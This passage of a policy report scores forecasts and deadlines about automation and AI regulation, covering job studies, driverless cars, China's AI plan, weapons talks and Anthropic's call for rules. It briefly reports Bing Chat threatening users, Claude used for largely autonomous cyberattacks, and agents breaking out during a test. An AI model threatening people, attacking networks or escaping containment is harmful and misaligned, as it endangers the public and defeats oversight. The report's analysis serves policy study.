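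This counts against anyone who used 47 per cent as a forecast of unemployment, but it doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, whose claim was about what machines could do. A shop that could replace its cashiers might still keep them because customers steal from self-service tills.

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a retail salesperson's by 2031. The truck forecast was probably too optimistic. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Waymo's cars are also off the freeways, so machines seem unlikely to match truck drivers on most routes by the end of 2027. The same researchers were too cautious about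 writing. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and language models could do that about three years earlier.

### Which policies used the figures

In 2016, President Obama's economic advisers used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to calculate that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, against 4 per cent of those paying more than $40. That December the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which cited estimates of both 47 and 9 per cent for the share of jobs at risk and called for more training and stronger unemployment insurance. The administration left office a month later, and most of its proposals went no further. In Britain, the Bank of England's chief economist, Andy Haldane, used the same approach in 2015 to warn that up to 15 million British jobs could be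 at risk.

The 2017 Budget that set the driverless-car target also promised a National Retraining Scheme, beginning with £64 million for digital and construction training. Ministers presented the scheme partly as a response to automation, though the Budget did not base it on the 47 per cent figure. They merged it into another fund in 2020, before it had become a full national service. Training can be worth its cost even if the predicted automation doesn't happen, but a wrong forecast can lead ministers to spend the money on the wrong people.

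### The young workers nobody had listed

Frey and Osborne gave computer programmers a 48 per cent chance of being automatable and application software developers only 4 per cent. They expected low-paid, less educated workers to be the most exposed, but the clearest sign of trouble so far is among young people in office jobs, including software development.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. By July 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent below its late 2022 peak, while older developers had kept their jobs. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to that of young workers in less exposed jobs. In the August 2026 update, the gap was 19 per cent.

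Economists dispute how much of this is due to AI. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law that made software development more expensive. To separate AI's effect from these, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same firm at the same time. This removes the effect of high interest rates if they make a firm cut all hiring equally. It can't remove a cause that affects mainly junior staff in exposed jobs, as when a firm that hired too many trainee programmers stops recruiting them. But the researchers also found the pattern outside technology companies, which is evidence against that explanation.

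In October 2025 researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the overall mix of American occupations since ChatGPT's release. That is compatible with the gap affecting workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, because they are a small part of the labour force. If overhiring were the main cause of the gap, it should have begun to close as firms worked off the surplus. It seems to have widened, from 13 to 19 per cent, if the two figures are comparable. AI therefore probably explains some of the gap, though nobody has shown how much.

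Older policies such as retraining schemes and unemployment insurance mostly help people who have lost a job, so they are poorly suited to graduates whom no firm has hired. In the United States, these graduates may not even qualify for unemployment insurance, which generally requires a record of recent work.

### The errors that recur

Scored separately on arrival, effects and policy, the forecasts come out like this:

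| Case | Arrival | Effects | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in the US | First rides on time, large services years late | Limited to some cities | No federal law, but states acted |
| Driverless cars in Britain | 2021 and spring 2026 both missed | Almost none yet | Safety law late, little done for drivers |
| 47% of US jobs automatable | Open until about 2033 | No net loss of high-risk jobs by 2019 | Early but small, and aimed at displaced workers |
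| AI doing junior office work | Earlier than the 2013 ranking implied | A gap for young workers, cause disputed | Late, if AI is the cause |

The most common mistake was to treat the date when a machine could first do something as the date when it would be widely used. Foxx's remark about getting into a driverless car became a headline about driverless cars going mainstream, and a list of jobs that computers might be able to do became a forecast of mass unemployment. As a result, the forecasts put the effects too early, by at least five years for driverless cars. A planner who added several years to every forecast would still have been wrong about young office workers, because the forecasters also misjudged which work would be affected first.

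The British government also misjudged its own speed. It gave itself about four years to put driverless cars on the road, but the legal work alone is taking nine. Much of the legal delay went unnoticed because the technology was late too. If the cars had been ready for general use in 2021, the law would have been about six years behind them.

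## How have the deadlines set for AI policy since 2017 held up?

China's government set dates for AI rules in July 2017, four months before Britain set its 2021 target for driverless cars. The head of the United Nations, AI companies and campaigners have since set their own dates, and several of these dates have passed or soon will.

### China's timetable of 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed governance goals alongside technical and industrial ones in its AI plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

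| By | Technology and industry | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries; core industry above 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world; above 400 billion yuan | First AI laws and regulations, and the ability to assess and control AI's security |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation; above 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and regulations |

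China met the 2020 governance goal, which was easy to meet because it applied only to "some areas". A government expert committee published principles for responsible AI in June 2019, and the internet regulator required labels on deepfake video and audio from January 2020.

The 2025 goal, which covered both laws and regulations, was more demanding. By then China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms (March 2022), synthetic media (January 2023), generative AI services for the public (August 2023) and labels for AI-generated content (September 2025). Companies also had to complete a security assessment for chatbots that could influence public opinion. But China had no general AI law. The State Council had included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. China therefore met the part of the goal about regulations, but whether it met the part about laws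 depends on how strictly the goal is read.

The plan is weak evidence that governments can time policy by forecasts. Its three dates are the final years of China's five-year plans, so they probably came from the planning calendar. The technical goals include swarm intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence but not chatbots, so regulators were reacting to a product the plan hadn't anticipated when their rules on generative AI took effect, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Promising some rules by 2025 may have helped them react quickly, but that deadline can't be scored as a forecast because the State Council never claimed that rules made after 2025 would come too late.

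### Two agreements due by the end of 2026

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots quotes him as saying they should "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". He repeated the date in 2025 in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*.

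Countries will miss the 2026 deadline for concluding a treaty on autonomous weapons. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The report describes the 2026 deadline as one for launching negotiations, which is easier than concluding a treaty. Countries missed that deadline too, because a proposal by Brazil and six others to start negotiating failed.

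Guterres set an unrealistic deadline for the diplomacy. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year". But a treaty in 2028 may not be too late. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets on their own in some conflicts, but militaries have not yet deployed such weapons widely, so a ban could still prevent most of their use.

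Campaigners set the other deadline in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". That gave governments about fifteen months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than ten years to negotiate. Governments had reached no such agreement by 24 November 2026, when Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports. The signatories warned only that control would become harder "in the coming years", so missing the date does not show whether they were right about the danger.

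### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic's call for governments to act within eighteen months is a better test, because the company gave its evidence and said what it wanted. It published the call on 31 October 2024, so the deadline was the end of April 2026.

The forecast behind it dates from July 2023, when Amodei (2023) told a Senate committee to make policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. His most specific claim was about biological weapons. Fox News quotes him as saying that the AI tools of the time could fill in some of the steps towards making one, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems of 2025 or 2026, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would supply all the missing pieces and let "many more actors" carry out large-scale attacks.

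By October 2024 the claim covered more dangers but was less specific about each. Anthropic wrote that about a year earlier it had warned that frontier models "might pose real risks" within two to three years, both in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would be hard to show that a model did not pose a real risk, whereas outsiders could look for what Amodei originally described.

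Anthropic supported its warning with two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real faults in software, and GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions written for people with doctorates.

| Benchmark | First score | Later | Latest in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (October 2023) | 13.5% (March 2024) | 49% (October 2024) |
| GPQA, hardest section | 38.8% (November 2023) | 59.4% (June 2024) | 77.3% (September 2024) |

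Human experts score 81.2 per cent on the GPQA questions, so the best model had nearly caught up with them in under a year.

The SWE-bench trend looks steeper than it was because the first two scores come from the original problems and the 49 per cent from SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which reviewers had removed unclear or unfair problems. When OpenAI introduced the subset in August 2024, its GPT-4o model scored 33.2 per cent on it, against 16 per cent on the original. If the March score had also doubled on the subset, the rise over the next seven months would still have been very fast, but from 27 to 49 per cent instead of from 13.5 to 49.

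Test scores were better evidence of danger for hacking than for biology. A system that can find and repair a fault in a large program has much of the skill needed to find and exploit one. Answering questions about biology is further from growing a virus, which takes equipment and practical skill. Anthropic itself wrote that frontier models gave people only a little more help with biological weapons than the internet and existing software did, but that the difference was growing rapidly.

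### What had happened by the deadline

The cyber forecast came true roughly on time. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work and a few of the attacks succeeding. In April 2026, the month of the deadline, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an opinion piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) says the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people had believed to be highly secure. He also calls it the most powerful cyber weapon in history, which is harder to establish. Even half that number of vulnerabilities would have been a real danger in attackers' hands, and the capability arrived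 about two and a half years after the warning.

Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised biology trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

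The trial is evidence against the claim that AI models of mid-2025 could turn many beginners into capable virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since those percentages represent only about four and five people. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial has used the models of 2026.

The main evidence on newer models comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. Because the finding concerns well-resourced groups, which need help least, it supports the loose version of the warning, that models might pose real risks, but not Amodei's version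 about "many more actors".

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks, 35 months after he told senators to expect a substantial risk in two to three years. He forecast a risk, not an attack, so his forecast can't be called flatly wrong. But by his own account, the biological danger he had described most precisely was running late, while the cyber danger that Anthropic added later had arrived.

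### What governments had done by then

Anthropic wanted developers to publish their safety policies and the results of risk tests on each new generation of models. As a prototype, it offered its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. It preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it suggested state laws as a fallback.

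| What Anthropic asked for | Position on 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers must publish safety policies and risk tests | In force in California; signed but not in force in New York |
| Someone checks that what they publish is accurate | California can fine developers for false statements, but requires no regular outside audit |
| Incentives to make the policies effective | Weak: California's developers mostly choose their own standards |
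| A US federal law, if possible | None |

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models also applied by then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Amodei's essay also lists an Illinois law among those that Anthropic helped to pass. The essay dates the law to early 2026, but legislators passed it after the deadline.

Governments therefore acted within eighteen months only if one state's disclosure law counts as acting. Anthropic was right about which level of government would move first. But governments did not have rules that would keep a dangerous model off the market. When Anthropic was about to finish Mythos Preview, no American law required anyone outside the company to test it, and Anthropic itself decided to withhold it.

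Amodei said in June that the first government measures were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He says 2023 and 2024 were too early for compulsory tests, but he told a Senate hearing in 2023 that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. He may have changed his mind in between, and for good reasons. But part of the lag he complains of comes from his own company's narrower request in 2024.

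He also does not mention in the essay that the eighteen months had run out, or say what harm Anthropic thought the missed deadline had done.

### Did the window close?

Anthropic had said that the window for "proactive risk prevention" was closing fast. For hacking, it did close in a narrow sense, because it is now too late to pass a law before the danger arises. But a law can still reduce the harm from the next model and from copies of this one, so the policy window as a whole stayed open.

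Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, is only a discussion draft. It would place government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

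The fact that people are still proposing rules shows only that they think rules would help. A case in which a late rule worked would be better evidence, but there is none yet, because the binding American rules that Amodei wants do not exist. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, says in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, delay makes effective regulation gradually harder, and there is no single date after which it is too late.

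The lead time was also longer than the deadline allowed for. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress had skipped drafting and debate and enacted it the day Anthropic published its call, most of the law would have taken effect just as the deadline expired. Eighteen months was enough for a disclosure law like California's but far too short for a system of compulsory testing.

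Anthropic had also predicted that if governments delayed, they might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". The shutdown bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach offers some support for this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents broke out during a structured test, and OpenAI had not released the model, so the bill, read literally, would not cover the incident that prompted it. It is still only a bill, and Congress could easily fix this.

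### The deadlines still running

OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress on 9 September 2026 to act before it adjourns, which it must do by 3 January 2027. He suggested that the political opening might not last, a suggestion that already looks doubtful. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut". The elections then seem to have widened the opening. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

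The new majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are too small to override a veto without votes from the other party, and President Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back. Congress has also missed earlier chances to act. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Senator John Hickenlooper complains that too little has happened since Democrats formed an AI working group three years ago. If the next Congress passes a strong law anyway, Lehane will have been wrong about the politics. He also claimed that time to build safeguards is running out. If he meant that Congress had to act in 2026, a law passed in 2027 or 2028 that demonstrably kept a dangerous model from release would be evidence against that claim.

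Hinton's "maybe a year" runs until about September 2027. The absence of a disaster by then would not refute him, since he gave no probability and did not say that disaster would follow at once. His claim that later action would be too late would look wrong if Congress passed its first binding law in 2028 and companies could still correct or shut down every model it covered. It would look right if a developer permanently lost control of a system before then.

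Some of the bills he might be expected to welcome would also miss his deadline. If the SAFE AI Act became law on the first day of the new Congress, most of it would take effect in July 2028, about ten months after his deadline. Lieu's shutdown bill, with rules due 90 days after enactment, could meet the deadline if Congress passed it by early summer 2027.

Amodei, who called in September for the industry to slow down, has asked for "an extra year or two". He is asking for time, not predicting how much is left, so events cannot falsify the number directly. They could still show that the request was mistaken in one of three ways:

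- Outside testers find that safeguards are keeping up with new models at the present pace, in which case the extra time was unnecessary.
- Companies slow down, but neither researchers nor legislators use the time for anything that they would not have done anyway.
- A less careful rival catches up during the slowdown, so the extra time exists only for the companies that gave up their lead.

Goldstein thinks the last of these is the main obstacle, since he sees little chance that China would join. Anthropic conceded in June that a useful pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop together and check on each other. It added that comparable weapons inspection systems took decades to build. An extra year would not cover the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act, but two years would.

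Guterres's new deadline, November 2027, is easier to meet because a "framework" could be a treaty with inspectors or just a declaration. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so he won't be accountable for whether it is met. It would still count against him if countries adopted a framework in time and then ignored it.

The dates that officials and companies set on 3 December are much easier to check. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary. A company could meet both dates by hiring an undemanding auditor and setting low standards, so anyone scoring the accord should look at what the auditors are allowed to see.

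### Warnings that change what they predict

A warning about AI can lead people to prevent what it predicts, and the forecaster then looks wrong even though the warning was useful. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent vast sums repairing software that could not handle the new date, and little went wrong. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few failures. But those countries used software that suppliers had repaired elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the danger was exaggerated.

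Mythos Preview raises the same problem. If no wave of attacks followed in the spring of 2026, the danger may have been small, or Anthropic may have prevented the attacks by withholding the model and giving software companies time to fix flaws in their products. Anthropic did this under policies that grew out of the same worries as its forecast.

An uneventful year can prove little, as an example with invented numbers shows. An alarmed forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 40 per cent without a law and 10 per cent with one, while a sceptic puts it at 5 per cent either way. An observer at first thinks each is equally likely to be right, and no disaster happens.

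| | Alarmed forecaster's chance of no disaster | Sceptic's chance of no disaster | Observer's new belief that the sceptic is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law passed | 60% | 95% | 61% |
| Law passed | 90% | 95% | 51% |

The last column is the sceptic's figure divided by the sum of the two. If the law passes, an observer can learn almost nothing from a quiet year. A deadline is testable only if the forecaster gives both probabilities in advance, and hardly anyone who sets a deadline does this.

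This problem affects claims about capability less, because testers can measure what a model does with its safeguards switched off, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, and a law about release does not change the result. It is therefore usually easier to check whether a capability arrived when predicted than whether the predicted harm occurred.

Warnings can also bring about what they predict, because a senator who hears in September that it is too late to act before an election may stop trying.

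### Who gains from a deadline

Several of these deadlines come from companies that the resulting law would regulate. A company may gain from such a law if it already complies and its rivals don't. Anthropic asked for rules modelled on its own policy, and in 2026 it published a draft law on testing and promised substantial money to promote it. A company that warns that its product could threaten national security is also, in effect, advertising the product's capability to customers and investors.

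The same companies have reasons to want less regulation. Compulsory tests could delay their releases, and under Amodei's proposal the government could block an Anthropic model. OpenAI's Lehane endorsed four California bills in September, and wrote that the company had previously declined to support some of them but reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. The endorsement alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding honestly to evidence or trying to shape laws that were coming anyway.

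Campaigners and politicians also have an interest in setting deadlines. Campaigners need urgency to attract supporters, and politicians get attention when they set a date but seldom face questions when it passes. People who say there is no hurry may have interests too, if they sell chips or models that rules would restrict. Hinton has less at stake than most. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, but his independence doesn't make his estimate of one year any better supported.

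This affects which evidence deserves weight, though it doesn't show that any forecast is false. Outside evidence supports Anthropic's cyber warning, since software makers have disclosed large numbers of serious flaws in their own products since Mythos Preview appeared. On biology, outsiders ran the trial of beginners, and its result was less alarming than the company's forecast. The judgement that Mythos 5 helps well-resourced groups but falls short of the threshold for novel weapons rests on Anthropic's own tests. An alarming result there would strengthen the company's case for regulation but also oblige it to adopt more expensive safeguards, so it has reasons to want either result.

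## Should governments act early, wait, or tie rules to events?

A government that distrusts the published deadlines still has to decide when to act. It can make rules before it knows exactly what AI will do, wait for better evidence, or write rules now that take effect only when some event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. All three respond to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer before anyone understands it.

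### The case for acting early

Many people think governments should plan for transformative AI to arrive early because being unprepared would do more harm than being overprepared. Sarma and colleagues make this argument by comparing two arrival dates. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government isn't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives only in 2050, the government will have hired technical staff and built testing laboratories long before it needed them, but it can still use them for other purposes.

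The RAND researchers also give the counterargument that people tend to undercount the costs of early action, because those costs are spread out and slow to appear, whereas everyone can see the harm when a government fails to prepare. The break-even rule has the same weakness because it depends on an estimate of those costs. The argument from unequal costs works well for laboratories and expert staff but is weaker for rules that restrict companies, because such rules leave nothing useful behind if the danger never comes.

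Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, gives a different reason for urgency, which is that governments may no longer be able to restrain AI development by the time they decide to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) assumes they would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect each other. He lists fifteen developments that could make this plan unworkable and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

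| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Developers find more efficient training methods; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its files become public |
| Difficult | Chips spread to places that nobody tracks; more countries learn to make them; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |

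Training a dangerous model is hard to reverse because a model that may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. The files of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

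More efficient training methods would weaken the plan even if nobody broke the rules. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today and this trend continues, a developer could train an equally capable model on 100 chips in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in about 20 months at the faster one. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips much more easily than 100, so the time left for this kind of control depends heavily on a rate that researchers know only very roughly.

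Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until a company has trained it. So he wants governments to act now. They could find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and place inspectors permanently inside AI companies.

But if nobody knows when the point of no return is, it gives governments no more reason to act in 2027 than in 2032, and they may already have passed it. The argument supports measures that are cheap enough to take without knowing the date. Barnett says his measures would cost relatively little, which seems right for counting chips and funding research on monitoring. His claim is less convincing for restricting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering those buyers towards renting computing power, because that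 would strengthen the few large companies that rent it out.

### Demands for evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to adopt some kinds of rules sooner, even though legislators who want to wait often cite it. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with their systems. *Process* rules govern how they do it, for instance by making them register a model or document its risks. Poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on a food ingredient, but it makes a process rule, such as a nutrition label, more useful.

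Casper and his colleagues doubt that the evidence will appear by itself. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, though one could have helped other researchers. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing about dangers, because an opposing lawyer can show those documents to a jury. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. The firms that know most about a new technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

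A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded during launch in 1986. An official who looked only at results would have grown more confident with each flight.

Developers could object that documentation is a burden and that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what they propose. They add that if published evidence later persuades legislators to pass stricter rules, that is how a democracy should work. The first answer is a good one for large companies, but a start-up that has made no such promises would have more new work to do.

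Acting early on disclosure is therefore easier to defend than acting early on bans. The United States had done little of either when Casper and his colleagues reviewed its policies in February 2025 and found that it fully met only one of their fifteen goals, having a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but only in that state.

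### The case for waiting

An early rule may be wrong, and wrong rules are often hard to remove. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, gives two reasons. The first is capture, in which the best-organised interests, here the large technology companies, shape the rules to suit themselves. Capture is easier when regulators lack expertise and have to ask the industry for advice. The second is ossification, in which changing a rule can take so many procedural steps that an agency leaves it alone even when it no longer fits the technology.

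The two problems reinforce each other. A large company can afford the lawyers to comply with an outdated rule, and may come to like the rule because smaller competitors can't. If the EU's first draft of the AI Act had become law in 2021, companies would have built compliance departments around it, and some would have had a reason to defend it.

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to hold off on regulating AI until they understand its *marginal* risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in light regulation. But marginal risk is a sensible test for a rule that aims to prevent a specific harm. If a criminal can already use a search engine to find the same instructions a chatbot would give, restricting the chatbot achieves little.

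In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases against which to check the estimates. They prefer making society more resilient to harm from any source over preventing particular AI systems from existing or spreading. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe would have made the world less safe.

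Resilience doesn't require a forecast of AGI, since measures such as good hospital backups also protect against human hackers. But it takes years to build, because utilities and hospitals are slow to replace old systems. Like Toner's adaptation measures, it would also do little about a model that escapes its developer's control. A government that refuses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the probability were very low.

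Capture and ossification are good reasons to keep early rules short and easy to change. They are weaker reasons to have no rules, because companies can capture late laws too, and AI companies may have more money and influence in five years than they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to fund research on risks and monitor how AI systems fail, which is close to what Casper and his colleagues propose.

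### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of slow adoption

Economists have tried to work out when waiting is worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Their numerical example works like this:

1. There is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology has a disastrous flaw. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average.
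2. After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology wants to go back, but half of them can't. These suffer damage worth between one and five times their output.
3. Each year without a disaster makes a flaw less likely. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.
4. A sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

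If output from the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and output from the old by 2 per cent, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. The paper's formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years. If output from the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should take longer to adopt because they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth also means faster-growing harm. They discount future gains and losses by 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year is worth about 71 times the first year's loss (1 ÷ 0.014). If it grows by 3.8 per cent, it is worth 500 times the first year's loss (1 ÷ 0.002). A short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The 60-year figure therefore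 depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate, which makes it unsuitable as a timetable.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The government in the model can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set time.

### Gans's reply

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this assumption. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it.

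An invented example shows how much this matters. Using AI everywhere brings $1 billion of benefits in each period. There is a 40 per cent chance that it also does $3 billion of damage in each period. The expected result for one period is a loss of $0.2 billion (1 − 0.4 × 3), so a government that could learn nothing would not adopt AI. Suppose, though, that everyone knows by the end of the first period whether AI is harmful, either because they have used it everywhere or simply because time has passed. Ignoring discounting, the expected totals over both periods are:

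| How people learn | Can they stop using AI? | Adopt everywhere now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Yes | +$0.4 billion | 0 |
| By using AI | No | −$0.4 billion | 0 |
| With time alone | Yes | +$0.4 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| With time alone | No | −$0.4 billion | +$0.6 billion |

In the first row, the government accepts an expected loss of $0.2 billion in return for information. There is a 60 per cent chance that AI proves harmless, in which case the government gains $1 billion in the second period. Otherwise, it stops. In the last two rows, the government can get the same information without the early loss, so it should wait.

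Gans's general condition for adopting everywhere, when people learn by using AI and can stop, is:

> probability of harm < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)

Here b is the benefit, d is the damage, and δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff equation gives a plus.) In the example, where δ is 1, the limit is 50 per cent. Without learning, it would be b ÷ d, or 33 per cent.

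When adoption can't be reversed, the best choice may be to adopt AI in only part of the economy. If the probability of harm in the example were one in three, adopting AI in half of the economy would be worth about $0.17 billion, while adopting it everywhere or nowhere would be worth nothing. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

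The disagreement is about whether people must use AI to learn about its harms and whether that use can be reversed, and the answers differ by harm. Before a model is released, testers can find out whether it can break into computers, and nobody can recall its files once they are public, so Acemoglu and Lensman's caution fits this danger better. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that people can hardly assess without real use. A ban would also stop people from learning about these harms.

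Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of where adopting AI may be impossible to undo, and Gans's argument implies that nobody will know its effects until pupils use it. Together, these points suggest running trials in some schools before the rest adopt it.

A two-period model leaves out much of what makes AI policy hard, including competition between countries. Delay also produces no knowledge unless somebody does the research in the meantime, so Gans says that a government that chooses delay also needs policies to ensure that the learning takes place.

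### A limit on speed

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, and nobody can scale it back down. The regulator knows less than the company about the risks. The company is also keener than the regulator to go ahead, because it doesn't suffer all the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

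Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the regulator should set a maximum scale for each period and raise it as evidence comes in. The limit should match the pace the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself with only the information it has. The company may go more slowly. Because the company is keener to expand than society is, its caution suggests that it has learned something worrying, and society gains from the slower pace too. This policy gives the best guaranteed result of any when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

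They also prove that, under their assumptions, it is the only such policy that is *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to switch to another partway through. A threat that looks sensible in advance may not be time-consistent if carrying it out would later hurt the person who made it.

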